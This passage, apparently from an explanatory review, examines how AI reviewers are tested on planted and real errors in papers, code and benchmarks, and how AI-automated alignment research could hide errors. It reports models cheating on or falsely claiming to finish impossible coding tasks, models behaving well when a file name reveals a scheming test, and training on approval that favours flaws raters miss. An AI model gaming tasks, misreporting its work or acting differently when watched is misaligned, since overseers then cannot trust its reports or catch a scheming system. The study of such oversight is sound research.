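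Some participants probably judged the reasoning by its verdict. When the verdict disagreed with the standard answer for that situation, 27 per cent of people reported an error in sound reasoning, compared with 4 per cent when it agreed. Readers may also have filled in a missing step because it seemed too obvious to state, as people do in conversation. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and it means some misses were not failures of attention.

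Omissions were also the most common kind of error in unaltered reasoning from six AI models, according to an AI judge whose labels the team checked on a sample. They have both a large share of the errors, w, and a high miss rate, m. If research papers are similar, a test that plants equal numbers of each kind of error would understate how much reviewers miss.

### Reviewers who know what to look for

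Park and colleagues gave an AI judge the same task under three sets of instructions. In the first set, they asked only whether the reasoning contained an error. In the second, they defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. In the third, they also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing. The table gives the percentage of each type of item in which the judge reported an error.

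| Instructions | Sound items | Omissions | Contradictions | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Definitions of the three kinds | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Definitions and a check for missing premises | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

Under the general question, the judge reported an error in 31 per cent of the omissions and 20 per cent of the sound items, so it could barely tell them apart. Adding the definitions raised the rate for omissions to 79 per cent and left the rate for sound items unchanged. The judge could evidently recognise omissions already, but it didn't treat them as errors, or didn't look for them, until the instructions mentioned them.

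More pointed instructions led the judge to catch more omissions but also to flag many more sound items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items contain an omission and the rest are sound. With the definitions, the judge would flag 79 of the omissions and 180 sound items, so about 30 per cent of its flags would be right. With the extra check, it would flag 90 omissions and 450 sound items, and only 17 per cent would be right. The extra check also made the judge worse at catching the other two kinds of error.

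These figures complicate any detection rate from a test whose instructions tell the reviewer which kinds of error were planted, because that rate measures how well the reviewer finds errors it was told to expect. Nobody can write such instructions for an error that no one has thought of, so performance under the general question is the more relevant guide. Park and colleagues point out that this is circular, since what a critic catches depends partly on whether its operator already suspects that kind of error.

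The Cambridge benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues shows that the effect of instructions on a critic differs between models. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types (citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues), each at three levels of severity. For example, a subtle mathematical error was a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant one was an equation whose units made no sense. The best overall score was 70.6 per cent in astrophysics and 81.1 per cent in machine learning.

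Three models reviewed the papers under two sets of instructions. One was a one-sentence request for a journal referee's report. The other was 978 lines of detailed directions for checking citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues. On the astrophysics papers, the long instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 11.9 to 37.3 per cent and that of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, from 36.7 to 53.3 per cent. GPT-5.5's rate rose only from 60.5 to 61.3 per cent.

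The long instructions may have helped by calling for thoroughness as well as by naming the kinds of error, but the comparison is still useful. If a critic's score collapses when nobody tells it what to look for, its overseers have little reason to expect it to find unlisted errors. GPT-5.5's steady score is more encouraging, but the testers already knew about these kinds of error, which are also familiar to any model that has read about peer review.

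### Why the framing stays intact

All of these benchmarks start with a text that somebody considers sound and change part of it. Even when one error affects several passages, the paper's question, its main measures and the reasons for choosing them usually remain unchanged.

These ways of planting errors leave out flaws like the one in the record-keeping trial described earlier, which measured doctors' time instead of patients' treatment. The *FLAWS* method would list the trial's claims, such as that the new system saves doctors time, and then undermine one. It has no step that would produce a paper whose claims are all true but answer the wrong question. The trial's finding could be sound by Dycke and Gurevych's definition, because it follows from the conclusions, the results and the method. They also left the methods of their papers unaltered, because judging a method takes background knowledge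 and they wanted errors that a reviewer could detect from the paper itself.

Zubeldia and colleagues, who planted only objective, localisable errors, also set aside significance and novelty. Their general issues include contradictory statements and references to evidence that the paper does not contain. Their citation errors require evidence from outside the paper, since only the cited work shows that it has been misreported. In astrophysics, the one system that always retrieved the cited papers caught 46.7 per cent of these errors, and no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. Testers can therefore plant an error whose proof lies outside the paper if some document settles the matter, but there may be no such document for a poorly chosen research question.

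Human reviewers spend much of their effort on what these benchmarks leave out. Nguyen and colleagues compared the comments of three AI systems with those of human reviewers on 70 conference papers. The humans wrote 39 per cent of all comments but 80 per cent of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on limited novelty. They raised about nine such concerns per paper that none of the AI systems raised. Nobody established how many of those concerns were justified. The comparison may also be unfair to the AI systems, because it covered comments on particular passages and excluded the general assessment that some systems write separately. Still, it suggests that a critic could score well on planted errors while contributing little on a paper's scope or purpose.

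Experts who write their own test material could build a text around a bad framing from the start. *SciReview*'s experts come closest to this, but according to the second summary, their rules exclude rewritten definitions that leave the text internally coherent. This is probably because of the third condition for planting, which is that the tester can be sure the planted error is really an error. If a text uses a changed definition consistently, nothing in the text proves the definition wrong, and a reviewer who objects may only be expressing a preference. Many conceptual flaws have this form, as when a trial defines the better record-keeping system as the faster one and uses that definition throughout.

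## Testing reviewers on real mistakes found later

Every benchmark in the last section needed a person or an AI model to invent the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the types of error they planted may not reflect those that authors really make. A tester can use recorded errors instead. The tester gives a reviewer a paper as it stood before anyone noticed its mistake, then compares the review with the later correction or retraction notice.

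Using real mistakes found later removes two of the four conditions for planting an error, because the tester no longer has to think of the kind of error or build an example of it. The tester still has to be sure that each supposed mistake is in fact wrong, and to tell whether a review has identified it.

### How retractions become a test

Most of the material comes from two websites, arXiv and PubPeer. Researchers post papers on arXiv, often before a journal has reviewed them, and can leave a comment explaining why if they withdraw one. WithdrarXiv is a dataset of about 14,000 withdrawn papers with these comments. Readers use PubPeer to anonymously point out problems in published papers.

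Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, used both to build a benchmark called SPOT. An AI model first picked out comments that pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 cases from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer. It then removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material, such as a dataset, code or another paper containing the same image. The team also dropped papers from before 2024, which AI models might have seen in training. This left 58 cases from WithdrarXiv and 215 from PubPeer. From these the team kept errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, and checked each one by hand. SPOT contains 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

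An author's admission is a good way to meet the third condition, because authors have strong reasons to defend their work. It also means the tester doesn't have to take sides in a dispute like the one over von Neumann's proof.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, built a larger set, WithdrarXiv-Check, from 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn because of critical errors. Many of the withdrawal comments were useless for scoring because they mentioned only "some mistakes". An AI model selected the 2,190 papers whose comments specified the error, and a manual check reduced these to 1,225. Zhang and Abernethy also left out problems that a reader probably couldn't detect from the manuscript alone, such as an error in a core reference, a bug in the code, unreliable raw data, or a problem revealed by new observations.

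These exclusions are fair to the reviewer, who sees only the paper. But they remove many of the omissions that are hardest to plant, because researchers often discover that an argument left something out through a new observation. The remaining mistakes are mostly ones that somebody can point to in one place. SPOT has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images and 18 mismatches between numbers, but only two errors in the setup of an experiment. These counts don't show how common each kind is in real papers, because duplicated images initially dominated the collection and the team removed many of them.

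### From 21 to 90 per cent in a year

Son and colleagues tested ten AI models on SPOT. OpenAI's o3 did best, catching 21.1 per cent of the errors, and the next best model caught 10.1 per cent. Only 6.1 per cent of the problems o3 reported matched a recorded error.

A year later, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55.2 per cent of the SPOT errors they used, and that the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) caught 89.7 per cent. PAT runs on the same model, but it divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the reports. In one paper on Banach spaces, a topic in pure mathematics, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

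Jayaram and colleagues warn that their figures aren't directly comparable with the 21.1 per cent. Son and colleagues counted a catch only if the model gave the right location and an AI judge confirmed that its description of the error matched the recorded one. Jayaram and colleagues used a judge that checked whether the reported problem was logically equivalent to the recorded one, and a team member audited every grade.

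Changing the grader can change scores a lot. Zhang and Abernethy asked models to list up to five critical problems in each of 245 withdrawn papers, then used two AI judges to decide whether each list included the problem recorded in the retraction comment. o3 found the recorded problem in 80.4 per cent of the papers with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, but in only 50.2 per cent when o3 judged its own reports. Gemini's grading was too lenient. When a retraction comment blamed equation 13 and a model had criticised an unnumbered equation, Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that they were the same. Zhang and Abernethy counted a problem as found only if both judges agreed that it was, which gave o3 48.2 per cent.

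Jayaram and colleagues also used only part of SPOT, the 29 equation and proof errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. The 21.1 per cent covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images, none of which o3 found. On equations and proofs, o3 had already caught 62.6 per cent of the errors in at least one of four attempts. So models have probably improved since 2025, but by much less than the gap between 21 and 90 per cent suggests.

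The comparison between PAT and the single call is more reliable, because both reviewed the same papers and were scored by the same judge. PAT caught 26 of the 29 errors and the single call caught 16. With so few errors, PAT's true detection rate on similar errors could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 96 per cent. The reported scores also leave out false positives, which matter to anyone who has to read the reviews. PAT also uses Google search to check its report before finishing, whereas Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search for their models in case the models found the retraction comments online.

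### The same reviewers on planted and real errors

Finding out whether planted errors are a good substitute for recorded ones requires testing the same reviewer on both, since high scores on recorded errors alone aren't enough. OpenAI ran an early comparison of this kind in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model it trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT was meant to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, because those ratings are used to train ChatGPT.

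In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and explain each one. The team gave the contractors an AI critic and asked them to plant bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. For natural bugs, the team used answers that an earlier rater had scored low and identified a clear problem in. These bugs were less severe on average and usually easier for people to spot, since somebody had already caught each one. So planted errors can be harder to spot than recorded ones, as Andrews, Briand and Labiche had suspected of faults planted by hand in software.

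CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT also depended on which set of bugs was used. Before the team added a search step that produces longer critiques, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT but could be less thorough on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues attribute the weaker results on natural bugs partly to CriticGPT's more cautious critiques and partly to its using less computation in training. CriticGPT did better on natural bugs too when compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training. The skill it learned mostly from planted bugs therefore carried over, but a tester who looked only at planted bugs would have overestimated its lead over the ChatGPT of the time.

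On planted bugs, contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time. The figure for natural bugs is hard to interpret because OpenAI's two accounts describe the comparison differently. Both give 63 per cent, but the article's abstract compares the AI critiques with human ones, while *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compares them with ChatGPT's. OpenAI also cautioned that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. Flawed framings usually are, whereas CriticGPT's developers had worked on errors that a reviewer can point to in one place.

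Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Beyond Imitation*, using complete systems for reviewing papers. To plant errors, they had an AI model map the claims and evidence in each of 257 AI conference papers, then rewrite passages to contradict the rest of the paper. This produced 1,164 contradictions. The team's own system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), reads a paper three times in increasing depth before writing a review. It caught more than 70 per cent of the contradictions that undermined one of a paper's main claims.

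The team took the real errors from the test papers in WithdrarXiv-Check. The table gives the percentage of recorded errors that each system caught under two rules. The strict rule required the review to raise exactly the problem in the retraction comment, while the looser rule also accepted a similar concern.

| System | Exact match | Similar concern |
|---|---|---|
| MLR | 16.1 | 26.1 |
| AI Reviewer | 9.0 | 13.7 |
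| AgentReview | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| LLM-Review | 2.4 | 5.2 |

Teo and colleagues added the looser rule because retraction comments are often vague. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. MLR's review said that the paper had not convincingly established Lemmas 7 and 9, but the judge did not accept this as an exact match. The looser rule can be too lenient, because a reviewer can call almost any difficult proof unconvincing.

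Teo and colleagues report that every system did worse on the real mistakes. The drop is large for MLR under either rule, but less clear for the other three systems. MLR's score on the most serious contradictions was about four times that of the next best system, so the next best caught something like 18 per cent. AgentReview matched that rate on the withdrawn papers under the looser rule.

Part of MLR's drop may be due to the subject rather than the errors. The planted contradictions were in AI papers, which the systems were built to review, while most of the withdrawn papers are in mathematics and physics. Planted contradictions also leave traces. Human raters thought that 34 per cent of a sample did not flow from one sentence to the next. More importantly, the original claim usually remains elsewhere in the paper, so a reviewer can catch the contradiction by comparing two passages. But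 when an author makes a mistake in a proof and then relies on the result, the whole paper may be consistent with the mistake.

AI reviewers can also do better on withdrawn papers than these low scores suggest. When Zhang and Abernethy asked o3 directly for the most critical problems in papers from the same test set, it found the recorded error half the time, according to the same judge model. MLR uses a different model and has to write a full review, and either could explain its lower score.

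### When planted errors match the real ones

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, that making planted errors more like natural ones can fail as a remedy, even when the resemblance is almost perfect.

They trained small language models to solve four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the training examples, and followed each error with a statement that it was a mistake and then the correct step. To test a trained model, they gave it partial solutions that ended in an error and recorded whether it detected the error. Some of these errors were planted, and others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

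One model detected 94 per cent of planted errors in Sudoku but 8 per cent of natural ones. Another detected 83 per cent of planted errors in multiplication and 20 per cent of natural ones. When the team varied how much randomness the models used on the multiplication problems, the gap stayed above 40 percentage points for two of the three models.

The planted errors were of the right kind. Wu and colleagues took 100 solutions with natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for each solution, at the step where the natural error occurred. For every model, more than 95 per cent of the natural errors appeared among the planted ones, digit for digit. A complete list of the kinds of error would therefore not have closed the gap.

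Wu and colleagues think this happens because natural errors depend on context. They planted errors at random steps, but a model presumably makes its own mistakes where it finds the problem confusing, and the same confusion may stop it from noticing them. When one model failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time.

This undermines the assumption that planted and natural errors of the same kind are equally easy to catch, which the method of estimating how common each kind is relies on. The study is very different from peer review, since its models were tiny and checked arithmetic and puzzles. The concern is most serious when a critic reviews work by the same model or a closely related one, because the two may share confusions that a person or a critic built on a different model may not have.

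### Errors that came to light after training

A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training data ends. If a paper's retraction notice appeared before that date, the model may identify the error from memorised training data. The papers in WithdrarXiv-Check date from 2007 to 2024. Zhang and Abernethy think models are unlikely to have memorised individual papers, but still recommend testing on papers from after the cutoff.

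Any fixed set of papers goes out of date. Papers from 2024 were new to the models Son and colleagues had in mind, but a model released in 2026 may have trained on those papers and on the comments explaining their errors. Some of the improvement on SPOT could come from that training.

When testing a reviewer on a real error, the most important date is when someone discovered it. The hot-hand study appeared in 1985 and its error was discovered decades later, so a model whose training data ended before the discovery could be tested on it fairly today. The tester needs a description of the error only when scoring the review. The test can therefore show whether a critic can find a kind of error that nobody had described when its training ended, which planted errors could not have tested at that time.

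The drawback is that testers must wait for somebody to find the error, and by then the critic they tested may be obsolete. Errors found within a year or two are also probably easier to spot than those that take decades, so a tester who wants prompt results will mostly get the easier ones.

*ForeSci* (2026) applies the same idea to judging which research direction to pursue, using 500 tasks from four fast-moving areas of AI research. For each task, the model receives a library of material from before a cutoff date, and the testers hide later papers until they score the answers. Each task must also have a good answer that somebody could have inferred from the evidence available at the time. A test of reviewers would need a similar rule, because it would be unfair to fault a critic for missing an objection that depends on a later experiment. But the rule would also exclude errors that nobody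 could yet describe, such as the missing alternative to Newton's theory in 1750.

Testers can also use completed but unpublished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents received research questions from unpublished projects, so they could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Human researchers graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. Someone who has worked through a question knows which approaches failed and why, and may recognise a poor framing that an outsider would accept. A tester could compare an AI critic's comments on the agents' papers with these researchers' comments.

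This is one of the few ways to get test material about framing without planting errors, but it is expensive, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* covers only two cases. The paper also lists the lack of an objective ground truth and the researchers' own biases among its limitations. A researcher who chose one approach may judge another a mistake because it is different.

### The errors missing from the record

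Like the coupling studies in software and the Good–Turing estimate, all these tests cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. Recorded errors are probably harder to find than average in one respect, because the authors and any reviewers who read the paper before publication missed them. But they are easier to find than the errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Son and colleagues' filters narrow the selection further. For an error to enter SPOT, a reader or author had to notice it and say where it was, and the paper's authors had to admit it. Authors will presumably admit to a wrong sign more readily than to having asked the wrong question.

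An incomplete record also distorts the count of false positives. Son and colleagues treat their list of errors as complete, so they count any other problem a model reports as a false positive. The list contains only one error for 76 of the 83 papers, so a model that reported five genuine problems in one of those papers would have at most one counted as correct. Experts examined some of the models' reports in detail for genuine errors missing from the list and found one, a surface area in square centimetres that should have been in square metres. From this, Son and colleagues conclude that such cases are very unlikely.

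That may have been true of the models they tested, but other evidence suggests that unrecorded errors are common. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique rated only 6 per cent that poorly. The two groups of answers differ because CriticGPT had selected the more suspicious ones, but a tester who trusted the first rater would have scored all its reports as false positives.

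Authors can sometimes judge for themselves whether a reported error is real. Google offered PAT to people preparing papers for two computer science conferences, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Among the authors who answered a survey, 11.6 per cent at one conference and 35.4 per cent at the other reported that PAT had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. Nobody had listed these errors before PAT reported them. The survey can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors PAT missed in the same papers. The 857 authors who replied may also have been more enthusiastic than those who did not.

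### Errors in the answer key

A tester who uses recorded errors treats the record as an answer key, and answer keys can be wrong. One example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It tests whether AI models can solve problems rather than find errors, but it also depends on experts having the right answers.

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to *FrontierMath*, a benchmark made by the research organisation Epoch AI, and expert reviewers checked each problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) report that second reviews of a random sample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20. They considered this rate comparable to that of other major benchmarks and planned to reduce it with more reviews and rewards for people who found errors.

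In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with AI assistance had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid. A month later it released a new version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems:

| | Corrected | Removed | Unchanged |
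|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 172 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 12 | 7 | 31 |

The final figure of 42 per cent is about eight times the 2024 estimate. The two aren't exactly comparable, because the benchmark had grown and the final figure may include minor faults that the earlier reviewers would not have counted. But these differences probably don't explain most of the gap, since Epoch itself called the errors fatal in its May notice.

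These errors may have been of familiar kinds. The mathematicians knew that a problem can have a wrong answer or an ambiguous statement, and they looked for both, but they misjudged how many such errors their checks had missed. The second reviews in 2024 were a way to measure what the first reviewers had missed, and they probably failed because both groups of experts overlooked the same errors.

While the old answers were in use, a model could lose a point for correctly solving one of the faulty problems, just as a critic can for reporting a real mistake in a paper assumed to be sound. Epoch could correct the errors because people could still check what the AI-assisted review had flagged.

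## Why work beyond human ability makes the problem harder

When work is more advanced than FrontierMath's problems, people may be unable to confirm an error even after someone points it out. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research done by AI systems could contain serious errors that neither people nor the AI systems notice. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

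Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people study the next. The people and AI estimate the probability that the new system is *scheming*, which means strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the probability is low enough, developers release the system, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AIs doing this research are not scheming and do not sabotage it. They worry that the research could still be convincing but wrong, leading developers to confidently release a dangerous system.

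Their paper argues from history, hypothetical examples and other people's results, and reports no experiments of its own. Some of its premises have much more evidence than others.

### Tasks on which human judgement is unreliable

Experts can reliably check some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues call other tasks *fuzzy*, meaning that they have no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more people doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake.

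Alignment research has many such tasks, they argue, because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. Researchers instead run honesty tests or experiment on weaker models, then have to judge how far the results apply to the powerful system.

Bowkis and colleagues use the luminiferous aether as an example of a mistaken judgement that experts shared. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through this medium, and gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. The example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, and physicists did eventually correct this one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects mistakes in physics, and that it works less well in psychology,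 where hypotheses are harder to verify. They think alignment researchers can't rely on repeated testing, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* why some research is harder to evaluate. In some fields, researchers can check whether a number has improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Biologists and physicists rarely have one such number, but they can check their judgements against experiments and mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people have neither kind of check when they need a verdict, so they can only think about the work and argue about it.

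This classification depends on how people check the work, not on how much original thought it took. Carlsmith considers relativity a giant conceptual breakthrough but doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. His main evidence that people evaluate conceptual research poorly is that they keep disagreeing about it. Their disagreement is good evidence that many of them are wrong, though he notes that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

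Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is ordinary empirical science, and he is fairly optimistic about having AI systems do it. He is more worried about having them identify new threats, choose an overall strategy, and combine many experimental results into a judgement about whether a system is safe. He expects automated empirical research to help with these tasks too, for instance by testing which methods of checking work best.

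Planted errors are a poor test of these judgements because the tester can't be sure what counts as an error. A physicist in 1880 who wanted to plant an obvious conceptual error in an optics paper might have written that light needs no medium. Reviewers who believed in the aether would have rejected the sentence and scored well, while a reviewer who accepted it would have lost a mark despite being right. Testers can partly avoid this problem by choosing work that an expert can judge but the reviewer can't (discussed in the next section), but that method doesn't cover mistakes the experts share.

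### What training on approval leaves behind

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When an AI system writes research, raters mark it down for the errors they notice but not for the ones they miss, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be mostly ones that people are bad at spotting. As in the earlier calculation of what survives review, errors that are hard to spot become a larger share of the total.

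Training could also make hidden errors more common in absolute terms, because some errors make research look better. Suppose one paper in ten has a hidden flaw that makes its results look stronger. Raters approve 80 per cent of the flawed papers and 40 per cent of the sound ones, and after each round developers train the AI system to write papers like those the raters approved. Flawed papers then make up 18 per cent of the next batch, then 31 per cent, then 47 per cent. Meanwhile, raters would see fewer and fewer of the errors they can recognise, and could reasonably think the system was improving.

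The evidence for this premise is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of attempts. AI systems therefore sometimes appear to succeed when they have not. But the developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures do not measure errors that would get past a careful reviewer.

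A tester can imitate the effect of training by planting many errors and keeping only those that reviewers miss. *FLAWS* and the CriticGPT paper both did something like this, but a contractor or an AI model still had to be able to think of each error and explain it. Training on approval, by contrast, can favour any error that raters overlook, including one that nobody has described.

### Mistakes that a person would not make

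AI systems may also make mistakes that differ from human ones, and reviewers may miss them because they have never had to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system doing research that saves a test for scheming in a file called `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can see the file name, it may behave well only because the name reveals that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

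This error would be easy to correct once somebody noticed it, but other leaks are harder to spot. Language models can detect who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the wording of a test could reveal where it came from even without a telltale name.

Now that Bowkis and colleagues have described the file name, a tester can plant it. Renaming a file takes a few seconds, and running the test under both names would show whether the name changes the model's behaviour. Similarly, testers could plant the hot-hand study's streak bias only after Miller and Sanjurjo had described it. Before anyone describes it, an unfamiliar AI mistake could spread much faster than a human one, because copies of one AI system can repeat it in thousands of experiments.

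The file name is a hypothetical example, and Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of the errors AI systems make now are relatively easy to catch. They argue that this could change as AI systems take on work that is harder to check. If current errors are mostly of familiar kinds, planted-error tests are more useful for the work AI systems do now than the argument suggests.

### What was wrong with two papers by AI agents

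*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides some direct evidence about the errors AI systems make in such work. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for computing. The agents searched the literature, fixed faults in their computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments, with only occasional human help. The original authors still rejected both resulting papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

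One question was how to detect, without knowing the right answers, that a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate. The agent tried several signals from inside the model. None worked well enough, and it concluded that no such signal could beat methods that don't use the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting the numbers it learned in training. The agent working on it chose five traits, such as cheerful and formal, trained models on text typical of each, and measured each trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model could score well just by copying the vocabulary of its training text.

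Many of the most serious faults were therefore conceptual. Before submitting, each agent had asked another AI agent, which saw only the finished paper, to review it. The final AI reviews raised many of the same problems as the human experts:

| Human expert's criticism | AI review of the same paper |
|---|---|
| A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Negative results for six hand-designed statistics don't establish the conclusion |
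| The contribution repeats existing work | The paper largely confirms what researchers already believed |
| The five traits appear hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| The measure of the traits may be circular | It is unclear how a fixed word list measures verbosity and not topic |

These reviewers noticed conceptual flaws in work by the same model even though nobody had told them which errors to expect. The flaws were also of familiar kinds, such as hasty generalisation, unrepresentative examples and circular measures, and a tester could plant any of them.

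Noticing the flaws did little good. The AI reviews listed them alongside many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the criticisms as similarly important. They narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning their studies. In a known-answer test, the reviewers would have received full credit for naming the flaws. A test that also asked them to rank the flaws by importance would have exposed more of the problem.

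The reviews may also look better than they were. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance during revision. Because both papers were bad, the team couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. An outside reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts.

David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper on personality traits, remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which gave developers a space of traits to search when training new personalities. He added that he wouldn't put this in a review, which is understandable because another paper can have a different aim. But a framing problem can therefore be obvious to the person who knows the question best and still be missing from the review that testers would compare with an AI critic's comments.

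The study also gives some evidence against the worry about training on approval. The team read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more appealing. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the experiments didn't support them. But some of the team's collaborators thought settling so early on a negative result resembled cheating, because it let the agents finish a paper without solving the problem.

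A second run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar faults, but there are too few papers to tell how common each kind of error is.

### Arguments that people cannot follow

Future AI systems may also produce arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that such arguments might use concepts foreign to human thought, or rules of thumb learned from vast amounts of data. This premise is entirely a prediction, and it is the one that most clearly supports the strong claim that some errors can't be planted.

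A tester can sometimes plant an error without understanding the argument. If the argument is a formal proof that a computer can check, the tester can change a line and use the computer to confirm that the proof no longer works. This method works only for errors in the derivation, because the computer can't check whether the definitions in the proof match what people care about.

Most arguments about safety are not formal proofs. If a tester changes a sentence in an argument they can't follow, they won't know whether they have introduced an error, corrected one, or made no real difference. They could ask an AI system to plant the error and explain it. But if they can't follow the explanation, they have to trust that system, and the purpose of the test was to find out which systems to trust.

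Many researchers think this worry is overstated because checking work is much easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, have argued that people can often evaluate work they could not have done themselves. For example, a Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute.

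Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, argues that people could not tell, by inspecting a much more intelligent system's plans, whether the consequences would be good. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking work is generally easier than producing it. One clear exception comes from computer science, where it is easy to write a program that runs forever, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

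Both sides are partly right, because confirming that an error exists differs from confirming that there are none. In a Sudoku grid the two are equally easy, since a short list of rules covers every possible error. No such list existed for the hot-hand study, whose streak bias was easy to confirm but took decades to find. Leike and Christiano's point is most helpful when a critic reports an error, because people then have something specific to check. When a critic reports nothing, people have to rely on what they know about how often it misses errors, and they may know very little about this for errors that nobody can plant.

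The two agents' papers offer some support for Leike and Christiano, since AI reviewers could name flaws that the agents failed to avoid or fix. The team calls this evidence of a gap between producing research and checking it, but says it couldn't establish how accurate the AI reviewers were.

Carlsmith also considers the argument that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment on their own must think they could recognise a solution. He replies that researchers usually also know that their human colleagues are honestly trying to do good work, and they may lack that assurance about an AI system. He is also unsure how far AI assistance can extend human judgement. A large team of ordinary online workers would probably struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI systems debate it.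 Human experts might struggle in the same way with research far beyond their own ability.

However, people may not need to check the most capable systems directly. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each system assesses one that is only slightly more capable, in the hope that a small gap keeps the task manageable. Carlsmith adds that the first AI systems that do research need only match the best human experts, and he thinks their work would be substantially easier to evaluate than superhuman work.

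This is a good reply to the claim that the gap is too wide to cross, but a long chain of assessments gives errors many chances to get through. If each assessment independently has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A later system might find the error and warn people, but it is less likely to do so if it learned from the same data and raters as the system that made it. Tests with planted errors could measure how well each system checks the next while people can still confirm the answers. After that, developers would have to assume that the results still hold.

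### Errors that many papers share

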